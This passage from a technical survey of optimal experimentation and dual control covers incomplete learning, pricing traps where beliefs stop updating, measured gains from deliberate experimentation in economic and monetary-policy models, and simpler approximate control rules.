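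With two periods left, the best action is nonzero at every position. If the noise has variance 1, a small action u raises the expected squared position by Pu² next period but lowers it by (2 + x²)Pu² the period after. Acting is worthwhile even on target, at x = 0, because noise will push the position away and knowing something about the gain helps to bring it back.

### Which way to experiment

In the unknown-gain problem, experimenting always means acting more strongly. Grossman, Kihlstrom and Mirman (1977) used the same kind of linear model and found that an experimenter chooses a larger action than someone who considers only the current period. The direction is less obvious for a firm that does not know its demand curve. *Monopoly Experimentation*, by Mirman, Samuelson and Urbano (1993), gives conditions under which a monopolist with a two-period horizon raises its quantity and others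 under which it lowers it.

An earlier version, Urbano Salvador, Samuelson and Mirman (1990), *Monopoly experimentation*, sets out two requirements for experimenting: a change in quantity must make the price more informative, and the information must be valuable. Suppose the firm believes that one of two demand curves is correct, and the price it observes includes normally distributed noise. The price is more informative at quantities where the curves are further apart, so the firm should move towards those quantities.

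- If the firm knows the price at which demand vanishes but not the slope, the curves spread apart as quantity rises, so it produces more.
- If the curves are parallel, every quantity is equally informative, so it has no reason to experiment.
- If the curves cross, it moves away from the crossing point, which may mean producing either more or less.

Suppose a firm producing quantity q faces an average price of either 12 − 2q or 9 − q, with equal probability. The curves cross at q = 3, where the firm learns nothing from the price about which is correct. With no production costs, the quantity that maximises current expected profit is 3.5, so the firm experiments by producing more. If each unit costs 3 to make, that quantity is 2.5, and the firm experiments by producing less. The uncertainty about demand is the same in both cases, but the cost moves the profit-maximising quantity from above the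 crossing point to below it.

At a unit cost of 1.5, the firm's short-run optimum is 3. If a second period counts as much as the first and the standard deviation of the noise is below 0.25, the information gained by moving away from 3 is worth more than the profit lost, and the two directions are equally good to begin with. A small change in cost can therefore make the optimal quantity jump from one side of 3 to the other, much as the best action jumps in the unknown-gain problem when m changes sign.

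In studies of other settings, the direction also depends on the details of the model. *The Monopolistic Firm, Random Demand, and Bayesian Learning* finds that planning ahead can make a monopolist's current output higher than, equal to or lower than its one-period optimum. In *Learning, Experimentation, and the Optimal Output Decisions of a Competitive Firm*, a competitive firm that experiments with its output tends to overproduce, by an amount that depends on the model's parameters and the length of the planning horizon.

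## Does an optimal decision maker eventually learn the truth?

An optimal decision maker experiments only while the expected gain in future payoffs exceeds the current payoff given up, so they may stop before they know the parameter. Economists call this incomplete learning. One can often tell from single-period payoffs whether incomplete learning is possible, without solving the dynamic program.

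### Where beliefs can settle

Suppose the decision maker faces the same choice every period, with an infinite horizon, a discount factor δ below 1 and no physical state. The probability they give to each parameter value has no predictable drift and stays between 0 and 1, so it must converge. If it kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, a gambler could treat it as a price, buy at 0.4, sell at 0.6 and make unlimited expected profits from a fair game.

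Beliefs have no drift under the decision maker's own forecasts, which average over the possible parameter values. Beliefs are certain to converge under those forecasts, and therefore under every parameter value with positive prior probability, including the true one.

Let b* be a belief at which the process has stopped, and a* the action the decision maker chooses there. All the parameter values that b* still allows must predict the same observations under a*, or the belief would keep moving. The action a* therefore teaches nothing more, and the Bellman equation reduces to

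V(b*) = π(a*, b*) + δV(b*), so V(b*) = π(a*, b*)/(1 − δ)

where π(a, b) is the expected payoff of action a in a single period. If some other action had a higher expected payoff, repeating it forever would be worth more than V(b*), even if the decision maker ignored everything it revealed. So a* must also be the best action for a single period.

In *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control*, Battigalli and Lanzani (2024) give this proof for problems with finitely many actions and parameter values. They extend it to beliefs that approach b* without reaching it, if the best single-period action at b* is unique. They call the resting point a self-confirming equilibrium because the action is optimal given the belief and never produces evidence against it. An adaptive planner with the belief b* would choose the same action. Anticipating learning therefore affects which belief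 the decision maker ends up with, but no longer affects their action once they have settled on that belief.

The argument adapts Easley and Kiefer's *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (1988). They proved that beliefs converge under general conditions, but complete learning is optimal only in some cases, so the limit may not be the truth. To tell which case applies, one can look for beliefs short of certainty at which a single-period optimal action is uninformative. If there are none, the decision maker eventually learns the truth, however impatient they are. If there are some, whether beliefs can settle there may depend on the discount factor.

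### Settling on the wrong price

Michael Rothschild introduced the problem to economics in 1974. In his model, a shop chooses among a finite number of prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each one, and it observes only whether each customer buys. He showed that a shop that experiments optimally can still settle on the wrong price forever.

For example, suppose a shop knows that its usual price earns 0.51 per customer on average. It could instead charge 1, and its prior on the chance of a sale at that price is uniform between 0 and 1. This is the same bandit problem as the doctor's untried drug. With a discount factor of 0.9, the new price has a Gittins index of 0.703, so the shop tries it. If the first customer refuses, the index falls to 0.500 and the shop returns to its usual price. Sales at the usual price reveal nothing about the chance of a sale at the new one, so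 the index stays at 0.500 and the shop never tries the new price again.

If the true chance of a sale is 0.8, the first customer refuses with probability 0.2. If that happens, the shop earns 0.29 less per customer than it could have, forever. A second shop with the same customers might make an early sale and keep the higher price, so two identical shops can charge different prices indefinitely.

*Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) studies bandits of this kind in general. *Learning with endogenous information* (Bose, Magdalinos and Makris, 2021) summarises the result as showing that the Gittins index gives the optimal strategy and that discounting leads to incomplete learning.

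### Two demand curves that cross

In Rothschild's model, the shop cannot test small price changes because its prices are a fixed distance apart. Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that incomplete learning can also occur when the seller can choose any price in a range. In his model, one of two straight demand curves is correct, and the curves cross at a price between the best price for one curve and the best price for the other. At the crossing price, a sale is equally likely under both curves, so the seller learns nothing.

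Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, provide a numerical version. At a price p between 0.5 and 1.5, the probability of a sale is either

1.4 − 0.9p (steep) or 0.8 − 0.3p (flat)

With no production costs, the best price is 0.78 if the steep curve is correct and 1.33 if the flat one is. The curves cross at p = 1, where both give a probability of 0.5.

Let q be the probability the seller gives to the flat curve. A myopic seller, who maximises expected revenue from the next customer, charges

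p = (1.4 − 0.6q) / (1.8 − 1.2q)

This equals 1 when q = 2/3. At that belief, the myopic price is exactly the uninformative one, so the seller charges 1 forever.

| Belief q | Myopic price | Belief after a sale | Belief after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.821 | 0.173 | 0.248 |
| 0.500 | 0.917 | 0.477 | 0.528 |
| 0.600 | 0.963 | 0.590 | 0.611 |
| 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.800 | 1.095 | 0.820 | 0.783 |

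As q approaches 2/3, the price approaches 1 and each customer changes the belief less. Harrison and colleagues prove that, with linear demand curves like these, the myopic seller's belief never crosses 2/3.

The chance of getting stuck then follows from the martingale property. Suppose q starts at 0.5. It must end at either 0 or 2/3, and its expected final value is still 0.5, so it ends at 2/3, where the seller is stuck, with probability 3/4. If the flat curve is correct, the seller is certain to get stuck, because the evidence never rules out the truth and q therefore cannot converge to 0. If the steep curve is correct, the seller gets stuck with probability 1/2. A stuck seller earns 0.5 per customer under either curve, which is 8% less than the best price would earn under the steep curve and 6% less under the flat one.

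An uninformative price does not always create a trap. Harrison and colleagues try two S-shaped demand curves that cross at a price of 0.95. Expected revenue has two peaks, and as q rises past 0.54 the myopic price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12. The seller never charges a price close to 0.95, and the seller's belief approaches the truth exponentially fast.

### How the trap attracts beliefs

The myopic seller ignores the value of information, but McLennan showed that a seller who cares about future revenue can also fail to learn the true demand curve. For suitable demand curves, the optimal price stays close to the myopic one for every discount factor below some positive threshold, and the seller's belief still cannot cross the trap.

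Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, found a more general mechanism that does not need this barrier. In the example, when q is very close to 2/3, each customer increases or decreases the distance between q and 2/3 by about 16%, with nearly equal probability. One increase and one decrease together multiply the distance by 0.84 × 1.16 ≈ 0.974, so the distance tends to shrink over many customers, even though the expected change in the belief is zero for each customer.

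Their theorem uses the logarithm of the distance between the belief and the trap. If the expected change in this logarithm is negative in every direction near the trap, beliefs that start close enough converge to the trap with positive probability. If the expected change is positive in every direction, they converge to it with probability zero. For example, suppose that each observation moved the belief by 1.5 times its distance from the trap, towards it or away from it with equal probability. A move towards the trap would multiply the distance by 0.5, and a move away would multiply it by 2.5. One move of each kind would therefore multiply the distance by 1.25, so the belief would escape, even though it could now jump across the trap.

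Loertscher and McLennan also prove that, under smoothness conditions, the optimal policy is close to the myopic one when the discount factor is small. A trap that attracts a myopic seller's beliefs in this way therefore also attracts an optimal seller's beliefs if the discount factor is small enough.

### What patience changes

In this example, a more patient seller would not keep charging 1. Suppose that q = 2/3 and the seller charges a single customer 0.5. Expected revenue from that customer falls from 0.5 to 0.375. A sale would lower q to 0.58 and a refusal would raise it to 0.93. If the seller then chose the best price for the new belief and kept it forever, expected revenue would average 0.5057 per customer. The seller would therefore lose 0.125 once and gain an average of 0.0057 on every later customer, which is worthwhile when the discount factor is above about 0.957.

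With a discount factor this high, the optimal seller cannot settle at q = 2/3. The single-period optimal price is informative at every other uncertain belief, so the seller eventually learns which curve is correct. The trap disappears at a discount factor lower than 0.957, because the seller could run more than one experiment.

This trade-off remains even for small price changes. Moving the price from 1 by a small amount d lowers expected revenue by 0.5d². It also moves the belief by an amount proportional to d, and where the value function is smooth, the value of the resulting information is proportional to d². Making d smaller therefore shrinks the loss and the benefit in the same proportion, and the discount factor determines which is larger. Loertscher and McLennan note that in McLennan's model a very patient seller's price must jump from one side of the uninformative price to the other,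 so two different prices are equally good at some belief.

In a bandit problem, patience makes permanent mistakes rarer but cannot eliminate them. In Battigalli and Lanzani's example, a safe action pays 2 and a risky one pays either 3 or nothing. The risky action pays 3 with probability either 5/6, which makes it better on average than the safe one, or 1/2, which makes it worse. The optimal decision maker stops trying the risky action once the odds that it is worse exceed a threshold, which rises with the discount factor.

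K is finite for every δ below 1. If the risky action is worse, trying it once more loses at least 0.5 on average. If it is better, the decision maker can gain at most 0.5 in every period, or 0.5/(1 − δ) in total. Another trial therefore cannot be worthwhile when the odds exceed 1/(1 − δ), so K is at most 1/(1 − δ).

Suppose that the risky action is the better one and that the odds start at 1. A payoff of 3 multiplies the odds by 0.6, and a payoff of 0 multiplies them by 3. Since 5/6 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 3 = 1, the odds do not change on average. They either fall towards zero or pass K, in which case they stop at 3K or less. Their average stays at 1, so they must pass K with probability at least 1/(3K), which is at least (1 − δ)/3. The decision maker therefore abandons the better action forever with probability at least 3.3% when δ = 0.9, and at least 0.33% when δ = 0.99.

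Patience has different effects in these two examples because the traps lie at different beliefs. The pricing trap is at q = 2/3, where the seller is still quite unsure and information could raise revenue substantially. The bandit also has traps at beliefs arbitrarily close to certainty. At those beliefs, another trial of the risky action still has an expected loss of nearly 0.5 but only a tiny chance of leading to a better choice.

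### How common are these traps?

The pricing trap requires an action that is uninformative about every remaining possibility. Loertscher and McLennan calculate that, with k parameter values and n possible observations, such an action must satisfy (k − 1)(n − 1) equations.

With two demand curves and customers who either buy or refuse, there is one equation and one price to satisfy it. Two curves can easily cross, and small changes to them only move the crossing point. If customers could also buy two units, the curves would have to agree on two probabilities at the same price, which would usually be a coincidence. It would also usually be a coincidence for three demand curves to meet at one price, unless the seller could adjust something else, such as product quality. Loertscher and McLennan conclude that isolated traps are natural when there are only two possible observations, but not usually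 otherwise. With two possible observations, they can construct traps for any finite number of parameter values.

They also describe a situation where such coincidences are to be expected. Suppose that a regulator has fixed a firm's price for many years and then lets the firm choose. From long experience, the firm has ruled out every theory of demand that predicts the wrong sales at the old price. The remaining theories all predict the same sales at that price, so charging it can't help the firm choose between them, however many theories there are and however many units customers can buy. If the old price also happens to maximise expected profit under the firm's beliefs, an impatient firm may keep it.

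### Not knowing the parameter and losing payoff

A decision maker can fail to learn a parameter without losing anything. Suppose output is y = α + βx + e, where e is noise and α and β are unknown, and the aim is to keep y close to a target r. Kiefer and Nyarko (1989) proved that beliefs and actions converge in discounted linear problems with unknown parameters, and their proof does not require conjugate priors.

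If the action settles at 4 and average output is 10, the decision maker learns that α + 4β = 10 but cannot tell whether α = 2 and β = 2 or α = 6 and β = 1. The difference does not matter while the target is 10, but if the target changed to 12, the right action would be 5 in the first case and 6 in the second.

When the cost is the squared deviation from the target r, we can find every possible resting point. Suppose the action settles at x and average output at c. The derivative of the expected single-period cost with respect to x is then 2(c − r) times the expected value of the slope β, and it must be zero. If c = r, the decision maker hits the target on average without knowing the coefficients. Otherwise, the expected slope is zero, and average output may stay away from the target forever because the decision maker expects no gain from a small change in x.

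In the unknown-gain problem, where α is known to be zero, the decision maker can get stuck only at m = 0, where the best single-period action is to do nothing. As the two-period version showed, a small action u there raises the expected loss by Pu² now and lowers it by about r²Pu² next period. With an infinite horizon, this reduction recurs in every later period, even if the decision maker never updates the belief again. Doing nothing is therefore not optimal if r²δ/(1 − δ) is above 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, this holds when the target's distance from zero is more than a third of the noise's standard deviation. The optimal decision maker then eventually learns θ.

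In 1991, Philippe Aghion, Patrick Bolton, Christopher Harris and Bruno Jullien centred their analysis on the distinction between knowing the true parameters and knowing enough to choose well. They call learning adequate if the decision maker learns enough to obtain the highest payoff available under full information, whether or not they identify every parameter. They found that optimal learning is adequate, for example, when the decision maker observes payoffs without noise and the payoff varies smoothly with the action and has a single peak. Trying a nearby action then shows which way the payoff rises while sacrificing very little of it, so the decision maker does not settle away from the peak. With several peaks, a decision maker who discounts the future may stay at a low one because finding a higher one would require a large change in action and a loss of payoff in the meantime. With noise,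 one nearby trial reveals little, as in the pricing example.

Long-run learning can also differ greatly between policies with almost the same expected payoff. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, proved that there is always a nearly optimal policy that lets the decision maker learn every parameter the data can identify, and that other nearly optimal policies have very different limits. Discounting makes this possible. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 100 periods carries less than 0.003% of the weight in the total payoff. A seller could follow the optimal policy for 100 customers, then run as many experiments as they liked, and lose almost no present value. The discounted payoff is therefore a poor guide to whether the seller will eventually know the truth, although a stuck seller in the pricing example still loses 6% or 8% of revenue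 from every customer.

### Why passive learning avoids the trap

When learning is passive, no action can stop information from arriving. For example, the monopolist's belief about demand shocks grows more precise without limit, so it converges to the truth. The growth planner also keeps learning from the production shocks whatever they consume, even though their problem is not separable. Learning the truth therefore does not require control and learning to be separable.

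In the unknown-gain problem, by contrast, the precision stays finite even after infinitely many observations if the actions shrink fast enough. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) studies a controller of this system who estimates θ by least squares and acts as if the estimate were correct. The paper proves that the estimate converges to the true value exactly when the sum of the squared actions is infinite.

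In one simulation, the true θ is 2.5 and the controller always sets the action to 1 less than its current estimate of θ. An estimate of 1 leads to an action of zero, which leaves the estimate unchanged. The estimate converged to 1 instead of 2.5 in about 20% of the 2,000 simulated paths. The estimate cannot get stuck at 1 if the controller knows in advance that θ lies in a range for which the right action is never zero.

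A decision maker can also be sure of learning the truth in some problems where its actions affect the information it receives. Bose and colleagues study a firm that receives a series of opportunities to innovate and does not know how its past innovations affect the profitability of new ones. The firm sees whether each opportunity is profitable before deciding whether to take it. Innovating changes how informative later opportunities are, but the firm keeps receiving informative data whatever it does. They prove that the firm's belief converges to the truth exponentially fast.

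Even passive learning leads to the truth only under certain conditions. Different parameter values must imply different distributions of the data, and the prior must not exclude the truth. If the number of unknown parameters is finite, beliefs then converge to the truth under standard regularity conditions. But Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that in infinite-dimensional models, a Bayesian can converge to the wrong answer even with unlimited data and a prior that seems to allow for every possibility.

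If the prior excludes the truth, a passive learner usually settles on the allowed model that best fits the data. When actions affect the data, the best-fitting model can depend on what the decision maker does. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, show that the long-run outcome must then be a type of Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the action is optimal under models that best fit the data it produces. The decision maker can therefore keep believing a wrong model even when every action is informative.

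## How much is deliberate experimentation worth in solved models?

When a problem is small enough to solve on a computer, researchers can measure how much an adaptive planner loses by never experimenting on purpose. They solve the full Bellman equation for the value of the optimal policy, then calculate the value the adaptive planner's policy actually achieves as its beliefs change. The difference is the gain from deliberate experimentation. Published estimates range from almost nothing to nearly a third of the total loss.

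### One unknown coefficient

Wieland's *Learning by Doing and the Value of Optimal Experimentation* credits Prescott with first computing an optimal policy as a function of beliefs, for a regression with one unknown slope. Prescott found that this policy hardly differed from the one that minimises the current loss, unless the estimate of the slope was statistically insignificant.

The unknown-gain problem, y = θu + e, helps to explain why significance matters. If we measure the action in units ten times as large, θ becomes ten times as large and nothing real changes. We can therefore always choose units in which the belief about θ has a standard deviation of 1. That leaves one state variable, m/√P, which is the estimate divided by its standard deviation. Statisticians usually call an estimate significant if this ratio is above about 2. With two periods and a target r of 3, the expected total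 losses are:

| m/√P | Adaptive planner | Optimal policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 | 17.82 | 11% |
| 1 | 9.63 | 9.48 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 0.3% |

Experimenting helps little at a ratio of 2 because the cautious action is already informative. The benefit also depends on the size of the target relative to the noise, which has a standard deviation of 1 here. When m = 0, the benefit is zero for a target of 1, 11% for a target of 3 and 29% for a target of 10. With a distant target, uncertainty about the gain adds much more to the expected loss than the noise does, so it is worth accepting a larger immediate loss to learn the gain.

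In work presented in 2025, Wang, Colin and colleagues, in *Revisiting Dynamic Programming for Exploration*, solved a two-period problem with the same observations and a different loss, u² + 2θu + 2θ². This equals (u + θ)² + θ², so the best action would be −θ if the planner knew θ. The optimal first action minimises

(u + m)² + P/(1 + Pu²)

Apart from the sign of m, this is the same trade-off as in the earlier two-period example with the loss (u − θ)².

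Suppose m = 0 and P = 2. The certainty-equivalent planner does nothing, and its expected regret (the loss beyond that of a planner who knew θ) is 2 in each period. An action of 0.71 in either direction raises the first period's regret to 2.5 but lowers the second's to 1, so the total falls from 4 to 3.5. If m is 5 instead, the certainty-equivalent action of −5 already cuts the variance from 2 to 0.04, and deliberate experimentation lowers total regret by less than 0.0001.

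Wang and colleagues describe two periods as the longest tractable horizon. This limit applies more to formulas than to computation, because the belief still consists of only two numbers. For longer horizons, they reapply the two-period rule in every period. This approach did well in ten-period simulations but is not guaranteed to beat simpler methods.

### Two unknown coefficients

Wieland's 2000 paper studies y = α + βx + e, where x is the action and both α and β are unknown. Five numbers describe a normal belief about α and β. Wieland stored the value function on a grid and applied the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values almost stopped changing. With a discount factor δ, the error from stopping early is at most δ/(1 − δ) times the last change. Wieland stopped when this bound fell below 0.5%. The bound does not cover the error from estimating values between grid points.

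When the loss depends only on y, choosing suitable units again removes one state variable. The resulting four-variable grid had about 1.9 million points, and the computation took almost two days on a 1990s workstation. With all five variables, it took 15 days.

Adding the second coefficient reversed Prescott's conclusion. Suppose the agent wants y to be close to zero and estimates α at 4 and β at 0, each with variance 1, and with covariance −1. The expected current loss is

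16 + (x − 1)² + 1

The middle term is the variance of α + βx, and the last is the variance of the noise. The best action for a single period is x = 1. At that action the middle term is zero, so the agent is already certain that output will average 4 and learns nothing from observing it. An adaptive agent therefore chooses 1 forever and misses the target by 4 on average. With a discount factor of 0.75, Wieland found that the optimal action is 2.545. This action raises the current expected loss from 17 to 19.4, but it lets the agent learn from the output and so avoid choosing 1 forever.

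Wieland then simulated 1,000 runs in which the true values were α = 4 and β = −1, so the correct action was 4. The table shows how often the agent was still off by more than 1.

| Discount factor | After 20 periods | After 40 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same actions as the adaptive planner) | 11% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 6.9% | 3.5% |
| 0.75 | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

With a discount factor of 0.95, the average discounted loss was 43.7 under the optimal policy, 31% lower than the 63.2 under the adaptive policy. The difference in learning was even larger when the loss included a penalty of 0.3x² for acting. After 40 periods, a quarter of the adaptive runs were still off by more than 1, compared with 2.7% of runs under the optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.75.

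The 31% is an average over random noise for one true pair of coefficients, not over all the pairs the agent considered possible. The agent's initial estimates, 3 and −2, implied an action of 1.5 when the right one was 4, so this agent had a lot to learn. The expected gain under the agent's own prior could be smaller or larger.

A central bank can fall into the same kind of trap. Wieland's second paper of 2000 applies the two-coefficient problem to monetary policy after German reunification. *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate* (Wieland, 2003) summarises its finding that self-reinforcing mistaken beliefs can keep money growth and inflation away from their proper levels for a long time, and that experimenting makes this less likely.

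The 2003 paper adds lagged inflation and private expectations. The central bank is unsure of the natural unemployment rate, of how strongly unemployment affects inflation and of how persistent inflation is. Wieland finds that the optimal response to inflation is stronger than the cautious one and weaker than the certainty-equivalent one, except when uncertainty is very high and inflation is close to its target. In those cases, both simpler policies call for little action, so they produce little information. If firms and workers anticipate the bank's policy, the bank should experiment less.

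Tesfaselassie's *Central Bank Learning and Monetary Policy* studies a related model in which the bank does not know how surprise inflation affects demand. The optimal policy in this model lies between the cautious and certainty-equivalent policies in every state of the economy.

### When the unknown keeps changing

In all these models the unknown coefficients are constant, so a planner who keeps getting informative data will eventually learn them. In 2002, Günter Beck and Volker Wieland instead let the unknown coefficient β follow a random walk in the system x′ = γx + βu + α + e, where the planner knows γ and α. The three state variables are x, the estimate of β and the variance of that estimate.

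Amman and Kendrick (2014), in *Comparison of policy functions from optimal learning and adaptive control frameworks*, reran Wieland's program for this model with the drift set to zero. The target was x = 0, γ was 1, and the estimate of β was −0.3 with variance 0.25. At x = 1, the certainty-equivalent action is 3.3 and the cautious one is 0.9, so these two simpler policies differ widely. Amman and Kendrick compared the grid solution with one based on an approximate cost-to-go. The two solutions gave similar actions when x was more than 2 away from the target, but closer to the target the grid solution's actions were larger in magnitude. They could not yet explain the difference.

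Wieland (1999), in *Learning and Control*, asked whether drift makes experimentation more attractive. Drift has effects in both directions. Suppose the gain in the unknown-gain problem changes each period by a random amount with variance 0.01. Instead of falling to zero, the variance of the belief before each observation settles at about 0.105 if the planner always chooses u = 1, and at about 0.055 if it always chooses u = 2. The planner therefore always has something to learn, but what it learns goes out of date, which limits the return on any single experiment.

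Another way to model change is to let the economy switch between regimes that the planner cannot see. Svensson and Williams (2007), in *Bayesian and Adaptive Optimal Policy under Model Uncertainty*, study the system

X′ = X + Bi + e

where i is the policy instrument, e has variance 1, and B is −1.5 in one regime and −0.5 in the other. Each regime continues with probability 0.98 per period, and the loss is X²/2. The state consists of X and the probability of the first regime. They solved the problem by collocation, which represents the value function by a flexible curve and makes the Bellman equation hold at selected points.

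The two regimes' predictions for X′ differ by the size of i, so an instrument setting of 1.4 separates them by 1.4 standard deviations of the noise, compared with 0.8 for a setting of 0.8. A planner who wants to identify the regime should therefore set i further from zero.

Svensson and Williams compared the optimal policy with an adaptive planner and with a planner who ignores all new data. Total losses ranged from about 10 to 25. The optimal policy's loss was roughly 0.5 to 3 lower than that of the planner who ignores data, but less than 0.8 lower than the adaptive planner's. Most of the gain from learning therefore came without deliberate experimentation. New shocks keep pushing X away from zero, and the actions that bring it back also reveal the regime.

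Experimentation changed the policy most when the planner thought the instrument was probably weak. Adding a penalty for using the instrument reduced the gain from experimentation. The results were similar when the economy also depended on people's expectations of future policy.

### Two theories of inflation

Cogley, Colacito and Sargent found an even smaller gain in *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation* (2005, final version 2007). They consider a central bank in the early 1960s that is unsure which of two theories is right. In the first, associated with Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, planned inflation lowers unemployment. In the second, associated with Robert Lucas, only surprise inflation does. Both fit the American data up to 1963 about equally well. The state consists of unemployment and the probability that the first theory is right.

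The gain from experimenting was at most about 0.000025, well under 1% of the total loss. Experimenting made the bank learn only about 10% faster. Suppose the bank starts with equal confidence in both theories and unemployment is at its natural rate. If the Samuelson–Solow theory is true, the median time until the bank is 99% sure of it is 39 quarters with experimentation and 45 without. If Lucas's theory is true, the median times are 87 and 93 quarters.

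The estimated equations help to explain why the adaptive bank learns almost as fast. Let U be the gap between unemployment and its natural rate, and v the planned inflation rate per quarter. The two theories' forecasts of next quarter's unemployment differ by

0.0016 − 0.0497U − 0.2761v

The forecasts agree at one planned inflation rate, but that rate depends on unemployment. It is 0.58% a quarter when unemployment is at its natural rate and 0.22% when unemployment is two percentage points higher. Because unemployment keeps moving, the bank cannot settle on an uninformative policy as Wieland's agent can. An adaptive bank that gives the first theory substantial weight also raises inflation when unemployment is high, which moves inflation further from the uninformative rate.

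The gain from deliberate experimentation depends on how much weight the bank puts on inflation. In the main case, inflation has a tenth of the weight of unemployment in the loss. When Cogley and colleagues weighted the two equally, the adaptive bank varied inflation less and did less accidental learning, so deliberate experimentation became more valuable. When they gave inflation 16 times the weight of unemployment, the gain fell again, because both policies then kept planned inflation extremely low.

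Policies with similar losses can produce visibly different outcomes. When Lucas's theory was true, average inflation over ten years was up to 38% higher under the adaptive policy. In the main case, the higher inflation adds little to the bank's loss because the bank gives inflation so little weight.

### Climate policy

Climate policy involves similar learning on a much longer timescale. In 1999 David Kelly and Charles Kolstad modelled a planner who does not know how strongly greenhouse gases warm the planet. The planner learns from global temperatures, which also vary for other reasons. Higher emissions make the signal clearer, much as a larger u does in y = θu + e. But emitting more in order to learn would cause warming that lasts for centuries, and the damage would continue long after the planner had the result.

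Kelly and Kolstad estimated that learning would take on the order of a century. Andrew Leach showed in 2007 that it takes far longer if a second feature of the climate is also unknown. In Chang Hwang, Richard Tol and Marjan Hofkes published a model in 2019 in which the planner can instead pay for better temperature measurements. The planner can then learn actively without extra emissions, and the three found that large investments in measurement were worthwhile.

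### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What is unknown | State variables | Gain over the adaptive planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescott | One slope | 1 | Small unless the estimate is insignificant |
| Wang and colleagues | One gain | 2 | 12.5% of regret if m = 0 and P = 2, almost nothing if m = 5 |
| Wieland | Intercept and slope | 5, or 4 after a change of units | 31% of the loss in one simulated case |
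| Svensson and Williams | Which of two regimes holds | 2 | Less than 0.8, on losses of about 10 to 25 |
| Cogley and colleagues | Which of two theories is true | 2 | Well under 1% of the loss |

Some of the percentages are shares of different quantities. In the two-period problem with m = 0 and P = 2, for example, experimenting reduces the loss by 0.5. This is 12.5% of the regret but only 6% of the total loss, because a planner who knew θ would still lose 4.

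The main difference between the models is how much an adaptive planner learns by accident. In the two models with small gains, shocks keep changing the physical state, so an adaptive planner keeps changing its action for reasons unrelated to learning. Wieland's model has no physical state, and the action that looks best in the short run can stay the same for many periods. Patience does not explain the pattern. A higher discount factor led to faster learning in Wieland's simulations, but Cogley and colleagues' central bank, with a discount factor of 0.995 per quarter, is more patient than any of Wieland's agents and gains much less from experimenting.

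### Are the solved problems representative?

Amman and Tucci (2018) distinguish two main approaches to these problems, which are dynamic programming on the full problem and approximation. The first is feasible only for small problems, so every measured gain from experimentation under the truly optimal policy comes from a model with very few unknowns. The gains in larger models might be larger or smaller.

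Wieland's results suggest that conclusions from the smallest cases may not generalise. Adding one coefficient to Prescott's problem created many beliefs at which the best current action is uninformative. In a linear equation with k unknown coefficients, each observation provides information about only one combination of them, so the planner needs at least k different combinations of states and actions to identify them all.

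Shocks may supply this variation, and larger models usually have more of them. But the planner's own rule can make the variation less useful or even useless. Suppose x′ = fx + gu + e, with f and g unknown, and the planner always sets u = −0.5x. However much x varies, the planner can learn only f − 0.5g from the data. If this equals 0.7, the planner cannot tell whether f = 1 and g = 0.6 or f = 0.9 and g = 0.4. An adaptive planner normally changes its rule as its estimates change, which helps at first, but it changes the rule less as the estimates settle.

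The models with two candidate theories also make accidental learning unusually easy. Cogley and colleagues assume that the central bank knows every coefficient in both theories and only has to decide between them. They acknowledge that if the bank's real doubts are broader and vaguer, they have substantially understated how hard it is for the bank to learn.

A more basic concern is that all these calculations assume that the truth is among the possibilities the planner considers. Lucas wrote that grand social experiments are "best admired at a distance", and Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, also opposed experimenting on a real economy just to improve estimates. Cogley and colleagues suggest such critics may suspect that the planner considers too few models. An experiment to decide between two wrong models could do harm and teach the planner little of use.

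Cogley and colleagues also point out that the computed gain comes from the best possible experiment, and that many other experiments do worse than not experimenting at all. In a problem too large to solve, nobody can compute the best experiment. So even if a planner could gain more from experimenting than the small models suggest, they may be unable to find an experiment that achieves that gain.

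## How close can simpler rules come to the optimum?

A controller facing a problem too large to solve has to use a simpler rule and accept some loss. In small problems, researchers can measure that loss against the optimum. In larger ones, they compare rules with a controller who knows the parameters, prove theorems about long-run losses, or calculate a limit on how much any other rule could reduce the loss.

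### What each rule leaves out

| Rule | How it chooses the next action | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | Solve the control problem as if the current estimates were exact | Caution and probing |
| Open-loop feedback | Plan all remaining actions under the current belief, assuming no more observations; apply the first and plan again | The chance to respond to later observations, and so probing |
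| Added probing | Start from a simpler rule, then add random noise or a bonus for informative actions | Any calculation of what the information is worth |
| Second-order dual control | Approximate the cost-to-go near one planned path and search for the cheapest action | The effects of large changes in the estimates |

Certainty equivalence is optimal in the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, and elsewhere it is attractive because it needs only an ordinary control calculation. Open-loop feedback needs more computation, because the planner has to allow for the possibility that one wrong estimate will worsen control in every remaining period. Tse, Tether and colleagues (1972), in *Dual Control and Identification Methods for Avionic Systems*, mention a compromise in which the controller anticipates a fixed number of future measurements, but they consider it only slightly less complicated than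 the exact solution.

Rules that are cautious but never probe can stop learning, as the adaptive planner does when m = 0. Klenske and Hennig note that control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon.

In Rantzer's *Dual Control Revisited*, the controller probes by adding an exploratory term in the direction that past actions have explored least. The term is proportional to the size of the state, so it fades as the system settles. Rantzer proves that the system remains stable if the effects missing from the linear model are small enough. Those effects can be larger when past actions are more varied and the system is easier to stabilise. The proof does not guarantee a low control cost.

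Second-order dual control tries to calculate how much probing is worthwhile. Tse describes the method, developed with Bar-Shalom and Lewis Meier, which works as follows:

1. Summarise the belief by its means and covariances, even if it is not normal.
2. Pick a candidate action, predict the next state, and plan the remaining actions by certainty equivalence as if there were no noise.
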